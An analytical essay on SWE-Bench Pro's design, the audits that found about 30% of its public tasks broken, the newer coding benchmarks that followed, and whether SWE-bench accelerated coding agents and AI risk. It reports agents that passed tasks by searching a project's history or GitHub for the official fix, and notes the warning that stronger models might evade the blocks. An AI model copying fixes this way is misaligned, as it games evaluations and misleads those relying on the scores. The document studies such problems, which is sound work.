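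OpenAI's competitor Anthropic held the record on the benchmark when OpenAI gave it up. That is a reason to check OpenAI's evidence carefully, though researchers with no competing interest had found similar faults.

### How Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI said it would prefer new, privately written tests. Until those existed, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro*, which it had been using for several months. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, had released it in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) described a benchmark of 1,865 tasks in three parts.

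| Part | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI, which keeps them to check for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from start-ups | Scale AI, which publishes the results |

The open-source projects all use *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped this would discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. The licences are at most a deterrent, because the code is still on the public internet. The commercial codebases are better protected, but most published scores come from the public part.

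Scale AI also wanted harder tasks. By its count, 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Pro excludes small edits, and its average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files. The tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project supplies more than 100 of them, so a model's score depends less on its performance on any one project.

Scale AI built the tasks from pairs of consecutive *commits*, the saved versions of a project, and did not need a well-written issue for each one. People wrote the task descriptions from whatever the developers had left. They added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, the names and locations of any new functions. One task asks for a way to look up missing book details on Google Books for Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue. The requirements name the function, `stage_from_google_books`,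 which a model would have had to guess on Verified. They also specify the file it belongs in and what it should do if Google returns more than one book.

GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the additions and 8.4% without them, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the tests reject valid solutions if the model does not know what the tests require. The requirements also reduce the design work, since they specify what each function should be called and where it should go.

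OpenAI preferred Pro mainly because questioning models had revealed less contamination in Pro than in Verified. OpenAI found some cases in Pro, but no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, a critic who had used Claude to help audit 100 random Pro tasks warned developers not to switch to Pro, which the critic considered much worse than Verified. The critic found that many of Pro's tests barely checked the requested change. One task for the forum software NodeBB was to let people with an invitation register without an email address, but both of its tests still supplied one. The tests for another task, from a tool called Flipt, required a wrong answer. Flipt's developers had written an "is not one of" comparison that behaved like "is one of", and the task kept tests from before they fixed it. Someone else audited the whole public set, judged 15% to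 24% of its tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the benchmark's maintainers, but got no reply.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

Leading models' scores on the public tasks still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on Verified had taken about 15 months to rise from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 80.9%.

The starting figure exaggerates the improvement. It matches GPT-5's score at a medium reasoning setting in the first experiments by Deng and colleagues, who stopped each attempt once it had cost $2. At the high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% in the main results, for which they mention no limit. So developers may have been able to gain about 16 of the 57 points in 2025 by paying for longer runs. The rest of the rise is still very fast.

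The final figure comes from Anthropic's June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gave Fable 5's score as 80.3%, while R&D World listed Fable 5 at 80.0% and Mythos 5 at 80.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

As on Verified, the scaffold affected the results. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran models through one simple scaffold for its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the tasks with that scaffold and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The older GPT-5's scores differed by about 25 points between the two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did slightly better in CAIS's test than in Anthropic's own.

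CAIS also found agents that looked up the answer. A copy of a project normally contains its whole history, which in the original setup included commits made after the task's starting point. An agent with a command line could search the history for the official fix or download a corrected version from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but cautioned that stronger models might find ways around these restrictions.

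Such copying led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Replacing Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, changed the order at the top of the index. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

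Datacurve had published its own criticism of Pro in May, when it launched DeepSWE. It collected 789 attempts at 30 Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch met the task's requirements. According to Noqta, a technology website, Pro's tests had wrongly passed or failed roughly a third of the attempts. This is weak evidence on its own, because Datacurve was promoting a rival product and relied on a model's judgement of a small sample. OpenAI's much larger audit soon supported the general finding.

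### The July audit

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it and in the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

This time OpenAI used AI agents for much of the work. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two separate ways. In the first review, agents based on Codex explored each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

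Some tests were too strict, and some prompts left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. Pro's added requirements were supposed to prevent both problems. Other prompts were misleading. The Decoder described an Open Library task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests had low coverage and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers saw low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agents found.

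A model could score 80.3% even with 30% of the tasks broken, because some broken tasks are easy to pass. A task counts as broken if its result cannot be trusted. A score of 80.3% means the model solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents counted 531 sound tasks, so even a model that solved all of them must also have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105.

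Lenient tests explain only some of these passes. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Even if a model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second. In those tasks, the test was too strict or contradicted the instructions. The model could have passed by making a lucky guess, remembering the fix or copying it from the project's history. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

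Companies had known about memorization for months. In his November 2026 article on coding leaderboards, Ganhotra pointed out that OpenAI had put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's Pro score in April, with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said its checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench. Both companies still published the scores. Disclosing the evidence was more honest than omitting it, but readers can't tell from either note, as Ganhotra quotes it, how far to discount the scores.

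OpenAI did not recommend another replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing models, instead of more tests taken from pull requests.

Neither Scale AI nor the creators of SWE-bench seem to have published a direct reply to the audits. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that their tests might reject some correct solutions. In June, Ofir Press defended public benchmarks, but only against the general charge of memorization. In November 2026 the SWE-bench website still offered Verified and thanked OpenAI and Anthropic for their support. Its news list did not mention OpenAI's withdrawal.

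### What companies report now

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's February advice, and in June it was still publishing scores on both Verified and Pro for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the text of its June launch post named neither benchmark when describing Fable 5's programming ability. It cited a newer test, FrontierCode, and a customer's account of changing a 50-million-line codebase in a day. R&D World had no Verified score for GPT-5.5, in line with OpenAI's decision to stop reporting Verified scores.

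By the autumn, other tests had become more prominent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gave a score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working at a command line. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also named Terminal-Bench as the measure of agentic coding. The scores below for GPT-6 Astra come from Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products and copied the scores from OpenAI's table. Those for Fable 5.2 come from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

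| Launch | Coding scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.7%; DeepSWE v1.1: 74.1%; FrontierCode 1.1 Extended: 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28 September 2026) | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 70.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026) | FrontierCode 2.0: 49.1%; FrontierSWE v2: 69.9% |

Neither Verified nor Pro appears among these scores. The companies may still report them in longer technical documents, and independent testers such as Vals AI were still running Verified in September. Google's preference is less clear. Its Gemini 4 Carbon, announced on 28 October, appears in Anthropic's comparison with 41.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 61.2% on FrontierSWE v2, but Anthropic chose those tests.

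FrontierCode comes from Cognition, whose agent Devin helped make SWE-bench famous in 2024. Version 2.0 tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. This addresses METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Fable 5 scored only 29.3% on FrontierCode in June, so the test still separated the leading models. However, Cognition also develops coding models, so it has a stake in the results.

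The new tests have some familiar problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% on one version of FrontierCode in September and 42.8% on another in November, so a score means little without the version number. In Anthropic's November comparison, Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, noted that Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% one setting lower, about the same as the best result from the cheaper Opus 5.5. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so Astra's 1.4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's table is a difference of one or two tasks.

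In May 2026, the group behind SWE-bench released *ProgramBench*, a different kind of test that asks models to write substantial programs from scratch. By June, Claude Mythos 5 was scoring between 84% and 93%, and Claude Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. With scores this high within weeks of its release, the test may soon stop distinguishing between models.

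Companies have also begun publishing scores on tests that only they can see. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with its own earlier model on an internal coding test, and the code editor Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with a benchmark called CursorBench. Keeping the tasks secret is the surest protection against contamination, and OpenAI had called for more privately written tests in February. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair, or whether the company chose them because its model does well on them.

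### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should publish a score without an *audit trail*. The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same rules to apply to companies' internal tests.

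In 2024 OpenAI published its reviewers' labels for Verified, so outsiders could check the work. In 2026, Ganhotra notes, it published its conclusions about Verified and Pro but no labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, nobody can work out how well a model did on the sound tasks alone. For example, the model that scored 80.3% on Pro could have solved anywhere from 73% to 100% of the sound tasks. If it passed all 200 tasks that the agents called broken, it solved 387 of the 531 sound ones. If it passed only 56 of the broken ones, it solved every sound one. A list of the 200 task numbers would be enough to determine the figure.

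An audit trail would be harder to provide for a private benchmark because publishing the details could leak the test. An outside auditor could inspect the tasks in confidence, but the public would have to trust the auditor. The reviews are also expensive, and engineers disagree about what counts as a fair task, so a second score on a "clean" subset would depend partly on who chose the tasks.

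## Did SWE-bench speed up coding agents, or only measure them?

Jimenez and colleagues hoped their benchmark would help shape the development of language models. Some people who work on AI risk see that as a reason not to publish such tests. They fear that very powerful AI systems will arrive before governments and companies know how to control them, so they consider it harmful to make those systems arrive sooner. They worry about programming in particular because an agent that writes good software can help build the next AI system.

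To blame SWE-bench for speeding up coding agents, a critic has to show that:

1. developers worked to raise the score;
2. the benchmark drew effort that would otherwise have gone elsewhere;
3. this effort made agents better in general and did not merely add points;
4. the same abilities would otherwise have come later.

The evidence is good for the claim at the top of the list and gets weaker further down.

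### Effort aimed at the score

Scaffold developers worked to raise the score. Refact.ai said this was its main goal, and ByteDance's researchers compared ways of selecting patches on SWE-bench Verified itself. Cognition adapted the benchmark's evaluation harness to test Devin and published its version. The large laboratories have disclosed much less about what they aimed for in training.

It is harder to show that SWE-bench pulled people away from other work. The introduction to *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, the Latent Space podcast's December 2025 interview with John Yang, describes SWE-bench as ignored in October 2023 and as the industry standard after Devin's launch the following March. A product therefore made the benchmark famous. Cognition was about two months old when it launched Devin, so its founders may have known of SWE-bench when they started. But anyone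 hoping to sell an automated programmer had a reason to build one even if no benchmark existed.

Some of the university researchers who took up SWE-bench were already using language models to repair programs. Jimenez and colleagues cite earlier papers on this by Fan, who later worked on AutoCodeRover, and Xia, who later worked on Agentless. Researchers in that field already had other collections of bugs to test their methods on, such as Defects4J, a set of Java bugs from 2014, so SWE-bench changed how they tested their methods more than what they studied.

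Developers might also have found another target without SWE-bench. In July 2024, a commenter named Owen wrote under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that he expected a new benchmark mostly to replace a comparable one as a target. In late 2023, though, many of the other tests for agents involved tasks such as finding a café or cancelling an order on a website. If SWE-bench led some researchers to work on programming agents instead of web-browsing agents, that would matter to people who worry about AI helping to build AI.

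The dates are consistent with such a shift. New agents appeared within weeks of Devin, and entries on the Verified leaderboard multiplied within about three months of its release. The same dates would also fit if better models alone had made coding agents worth building. Yang and colleagues themselves attributed the wider turn towards agents to stronger models, harder benchmarks and practical uses emerging together.

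### Goodhart's law and general ability

Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Developers can raise an agent's SWE-bench score by making it better at fixing bugs, or by fitting it to Django, to lenient tests or to fixes it has already seen. The more they rely on such fitting, the less a high score shows about how well the agent fixes bugs.

Critics of SWE-bench cannot argue both that a gain in score reflected no general improvement and that the work behind it was dangerous. Only general improvements could have brought more powerful AI closer, since remembering a Django fix from 2019 does not help anyone build a better system. Every study that found inflated scores therefore weakens the case that SWE-bench advanced agents.

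Only some of the gains seem to have been lasting progress. When researchers disguised the code, the models they tested kept most of their scores, so those models were not relying mainly on familiar names and wording. But mini-SWE-agent later did well without the code maps and special search commands that entrants had spent much of 2024 building, so some of that effort had little lasting benefit.

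Even the general part may not have come from work on SWE-bench. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that results on popular benchmarks correlate strongly with model scale, and suggested that most of these benchmarks measure a similar underlying ability. A laboratory that trained a larger model would therefore expect a higher SWE-bench score even if it had never considered the benchmark.

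By early 2026 the score was also a poor guide to what laboratories were trying to do. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points lower on Verified than Opus 4.5. A company that cared mainly about this score would have had little reason to release the newer model.

Score gains that don't reflect better ability could still speed up AI by attracting money. Investors may believe an inflated score, and their money may pay for real improvements. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), whose author wrote one of METR's test tasks, suggests that this happened with METR's graph of how long a task AI agents can complete. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia described the performance of such agents as the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's estimate that it doubled about every seven months.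 The paper compares the graph to Moore's law, the prediction about computer chips that manufacturers came to treat as a schedule, and says METR's work both predicts progress and causes it.

One reply to the essay was that METR published the graph in March 2025, too late to have influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet or anything before it. That objection doesn't apply to SWE-bench, which came out before Devin, SWE-agent and everything that followed. SWE-bench could therefore have influenced these agents, but the timing doesn't show that it did, and the evidence that its scores swayed investors is only circumstantial.

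### Would the same agents have come later?

Walden Yan of Cognition has made the most direct claim that tests drove the technology, writing that "Progress in coding agents has largely been driven by progress in evals". He noted that Devin scored 13% in 2024 and that scores had passed 75% after two years of reinforcement learning. Yan saw this work firsthand, so his opinion deserves some weight. But a rising score doesn't prove that the test caused the rise, and Cognition has an interest in the idea that benchmarks matter because it now publishes one.

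SWE-bench most plausibly saved time by giving developers feedback. The basic idea of an agent was already public. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal in steps, had spread widely by the summer of 2023, although it did not yet work well. SWE-bench let developers compare two versions of an agent on real bugs and keep the better one. Yang and colleagues chose SWE-agent's settings this way, using the development tasks.

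But companies had other reasons to build coding agents and other ways to get feedback. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and mentions that production versions were already in development, more than two years before SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues began the SWE-bench paper by observing that companies were rapidly putting language models into commercial products, including coding assistants. Companies that sell these assistants also get feedback from paying customers, who will complain about bad code.

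The Codex paper also introduced HumanEval, which OpenAI wrote because it needed a way to test the model. This is good evidence that a lab without a suitable public test will make one. OpenAI and Anthropic now report results on internal coding tests, though it is unclear how good their internal tests were in 2023.

AI labs could also have used software tests as a training reward without any leaderboard. Programmers had been writing tests for decades, and a lab did not need SWE-bench to think of running them on a model's code. The public training sets owe more to the benchmark. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presented an environment built to train coding agents, and both it and the later SWE-smith set tasks the way SWE-bench does. SWE-bench probably saved university groups a good deal of work, but it is less likely to have given OpenAI or Anthropic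 an idea they would otherwise have missed for long.

Scores can rise quickly without any such influence, as they did on a later benchmark from the same group. Every leading model scored 0% on ProgramBench when it came out in May 2026, and an OpenAI model got the first pass about a week later, as Yang discussed in an interview with the data company Snorkel AI. Training a leading model takes longer than a week, so the ability must have already existed or been well into development. Some of the early rise on SWE-bench was similar, since GPT-4 could do far better than its first score once developers let it run code.

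If SWE-bench had a large effect, AI coding ability should have improved unusually fast after early 2024. Two broad measures of AI progress, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, appear to speed up that year. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that both may share the same measurement error. Even a real acceleration could have other causes, including the reasoning models OpenAI introduced in 2024. Neither measure isolates coding, so they cannot show what SWE-bench contributed.

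Public research on coding agents would probably have gone somewhat more slowly without SWE-bench, because university groups and start-ups relied on it for tasks, tests and comparisons. The case that it sped up the leading laboratories is much weaker, because they had customers, money and the ability to write their own tests.

### Who paid for SWE-bench

Some critics object that money intended for AI safety helped people who build more capable agents. The SWE-bench website lists Open Philanthropy, AWS, Modal, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters, without amounts or dates. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funds work on the risks of advanced AI. AWS and Modal sell computing services, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish scores on the benchmark.

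The original research had different backers. The SWE-bench and SWE-agent papers both credit the same US National Science Foundation grant and a research award from the software company Oracle. Neither paper's acknowledgements mention Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records a grant of $1,045,620 to develop a test for software-engineering agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who co-wrote the SWE-bench and SWE-agent papers, led the project. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* (2024) dates the award to May 2024, seven months after SWE-bench appeared and about two months after SWE-agent, so this safety grant did not fund the creation of either. The grant record does not name the benchmark it funded.

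The grant came from a call for proposals that Open Philanthropy opened in November 2023, a month after the SWE-bench paper. The call offered between $300,000 and $3 million for each new benchmark of agents on "consequential real-world tasks", and Open Philanthropy had distributed $25 million through it when it closed in July 2024. Open Philanthropy's *University of California Berkeley Software Engineering Benchmark* records another $739,866 from the call, and its *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* records $547,452.

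Open Philanthropy tried to separate measuring agents from improving them. Its call for proposals excluded work on better agent designs and gave as an example Reflexion, a design from a paper Narasimhan had co-written. At a webinar that month, Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, acknowledged that applicants would have to build decent agents to show what existing models could do, but he expected them to spend most of their effort on measurement.

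A forum user called defun criticised the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants because both went to professors who were developing agents. Narasimhan's online profile listed building intelligent agents as his goal. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded the company behind OpenDevin, an agent later renamed OpenHands. Owen replied that funding the useful part of someone's work can be right even if another part is harmful, and that whether someone has delivered a good benchmark is unusually easy to tell. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected that many such projects would be underwhelming.

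The exclusion was sensible, but it could only restrict how researchers used the grant money. A benchmark helps everyone who builds agents, including those who never apply for a grant.

### The safety case and its critics

Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would show in advance whether agents could replace people in common professions, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up AI research. Experts disagreed widely about this, and existing tests did little to resolve it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about scores on question-and-answer benchmarks but still disagreed about the danger. Open Philanthropy hoped that harder, more realistic tests would narrow this disagreement and help governments match safety rules to the actual risk.

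A company or regulator can also agree beforehand to take precautions if a model reaches a certain score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework worked roughly like this. Open Philanthropy warned in its 2025 call for research on evaluations that these tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

SWE-bench only partly met these hopes. Its tasks came from real work, which the 2023 call described as especially important. But under the call, the hardest tasks should also take an expert at least a few hours, and reviewers expected few of Verified's tasks to take more than an hour. The call's example of a simple task was changing a feature in a small codebase, which is fairly close to what many SWE-bench issues require.

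Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme, wrote that she expected the work to shorten the time to superhuman AI but thought the benefits were larger. Her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023) describes a survey that, before going ahead, she sent to 47 experienced people working on AI risks. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

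Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. But Cotra chose whom to ask, and all of them worked in a field that stood to benefit from better evidence about AI. The survey also predates SWE-bench, so it is not evidence of what they thought of this benchmark.

Two respondents described what could go wrong in their published answers. Nate Soares had no idea whether the plan was good. He thought there was a good chance that such tests would "provide a false sense of security", and he saw no workable plan for responding to a dangerous result. Oliver Habryka leaned in favor, unless the money paid for something like a $5 million training run on many game environments. Grants were not the main source of funding for such training. AI companies could pay for far larger runs themselves, using tasks of the same form as SWE-bench.

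Paul Christiano made the fullest argument for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do are five to ten times as large as the harm from accelerating AI. He thought that developers and governments take too few precautions when they underestimate AI, and that people outside the field learn the most from public results. Christiano founded the research group where METR began and is married to Cotra. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage and barred METR's predecessor from applying.

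He also argued that faster progress on agents today would slow progress later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. Suppose that work on agents brings powerful AI one day closer, but a fraction *r* of that day comes back later. If a day of preparation then is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net effect, measured in present days, is

*rv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *r* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, which gives a result of zero. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for *r*, and if *v* stays at 2, that range gives anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. His defence of improving agents therefore depends on numbers that nobody can measure, as he more or less acknowledged. His case for sharing test results is stronger because it also counts the value of better information.

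*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this reasoning, along with the argument that someone else would soon do the same work anyway. It argues that anyone who takes the danger seriously should demand far more evidence before speeding up AI. That is a fair objection to a calculation based on guesses. It applies less to SWE-bench, whose creators were mainly trying to measure models, although they later built agents too.

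Another of Christiano's reasons has held up poorly. He thought agents were relatively safe because they work in steps that people can read, and he expected they might become as useful as people before they began seriously exploiting flaws in their goals. He contrasted them with systems that developers optimise as a whole, but by 2025 developers were training agents on complete attempts at a task and rewarding them for passing tests. Testers later caught agents searching a project's history for the official fix.

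Charlie Steiner questioned the safety value of these tests more directly in a forum post, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain...?* He could easily see how a benchmark would help someone build an AI that does research, by showing where it could improve, but not how it would help his own safety work. One reply said that regulators need thresholds, and that evidence might persuade politicians who doubt that AI will matter much. Another said that a lack of benchmarks was not holding developers back, so one more would hardly change the pace of progress.

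Others doubt that test results will ever lead to restrictions. In a February 2026 discussion, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, forum user NickLaing argued that benchmarks probably do slight harm by giving companies better tools, more investment and a contest to win. Michael Dickens guessed that politicians pay more attention to what AI can obviously do, such as write good code, than to benchmark scores.

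The history of SWE-bench partly supports these doubts. Under OpenAI's framework, a much higher score would not by itself have stopped a launch. The early results were also falsely reassuring, as Soares had feared, because Cosine soon got far better performance from GPT-4o than OpenAI had in its own safety test. Still, the public could see that coding agents were improving quickly, and would have known less if the laboratories had kept the results to themselves.

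### Designs that give developers less to aim at

SWE-bench made its tasks, tests, reference solutions and harness public, along with a training set. A designer worried about speeding up coding agents could have withheld some of this.

| Choice | What it would limit | What developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test tasks secret | Memorising fixes and tuning on the test | Train on similar tasks |
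| Release no training set | Quick imitation of human fixes | Collect their own from GitHub |
| Delay publication | Early use as a target | Use or invent another test |
| Let only approved evaluators run it | Repeated checks while building a system | Build a private copy from the description |

Keeping tasks secret is the best way to protect the measurement, which is why Scale AI held back part of SWE-Bench Pro. But if developers cannot fit their systems to particular tasks, they have to make those systems better in general. A benchmark that is hard to game may therefore speed up progress more than one whose tasks have leaked, which is a drawback for anyone trying to slow AI down.

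Public task descriptions can also help a developer train for a benchmark, even if the answers are secret. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that METR's source of tasks included a public description of each one. A developer could use these descriptions to create similar training problems or buy such problems from a supplier. Hiding the descriptions too would make this harder, but outsiders would then have little idea what the score measured.

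Withholding the SWE-bench training set would probably have changed little. SWE-Llama, the model trained on it, did poorly under realistic conditions, and other projects later built training sets that worked much better. Those projects needed only the published method of combining a codebase, an issue and tests, and the SWE-bench paper could hardly have explained its results without describing that method.

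A delay would have helped only if nobody else had built a similar test in the meantime. It would also have kept the evidence from governments and forecasters, who were supposed to benefit most. By Christiano's reasoning, it could even have done harm, because a burst of investment would have come later, when AI systems were already more powerful.

Restricting who can run the test would do more to stop developers from using it as a daily guide. ByteDance's researchers could not have compared their patch selectors on Verified if an outside evaluator had allowed one official run per system. Evaluators can share tasks privately, and a standard format that the UK's AI Safety Institute adopted from METR makes this easier. METR's predecessor went further in 2023 by withholding the details of the agents it had tested, although Christiano thought it should eventually publish more.

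Keeping a test away from a company is harder when the company evaluates its own models, as OpenAI did with Verified. Its safety team needed the score, which was also useful to the people improving the model. Outside evaluators could take over the testing if companies gave them enough access, which Open Philanthropy offered to fund in 2025. The public would then have to trust the evaluators' reports.

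A benchmark's designer can also choose what a higher score would mean. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* favors tests of how easily people can monitor an AI system, because a company that competes on such a test has to make its system easier to monitor. That kind of test could not replace SWE-bench, because a government could not use it to learn how well agents can program.

Slow and expensive tests may be a reasonable compromise for measuring programming itself. In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy was willing to accept a benchmark with only ten or twenty tasks, even if each cost thousands of dollars to run and needed a person to judge it. Such a test could show whether an agent can do a day's work, but a developer would struggle to use it as a training reward, because training takes thousands of automatically graded attempts.
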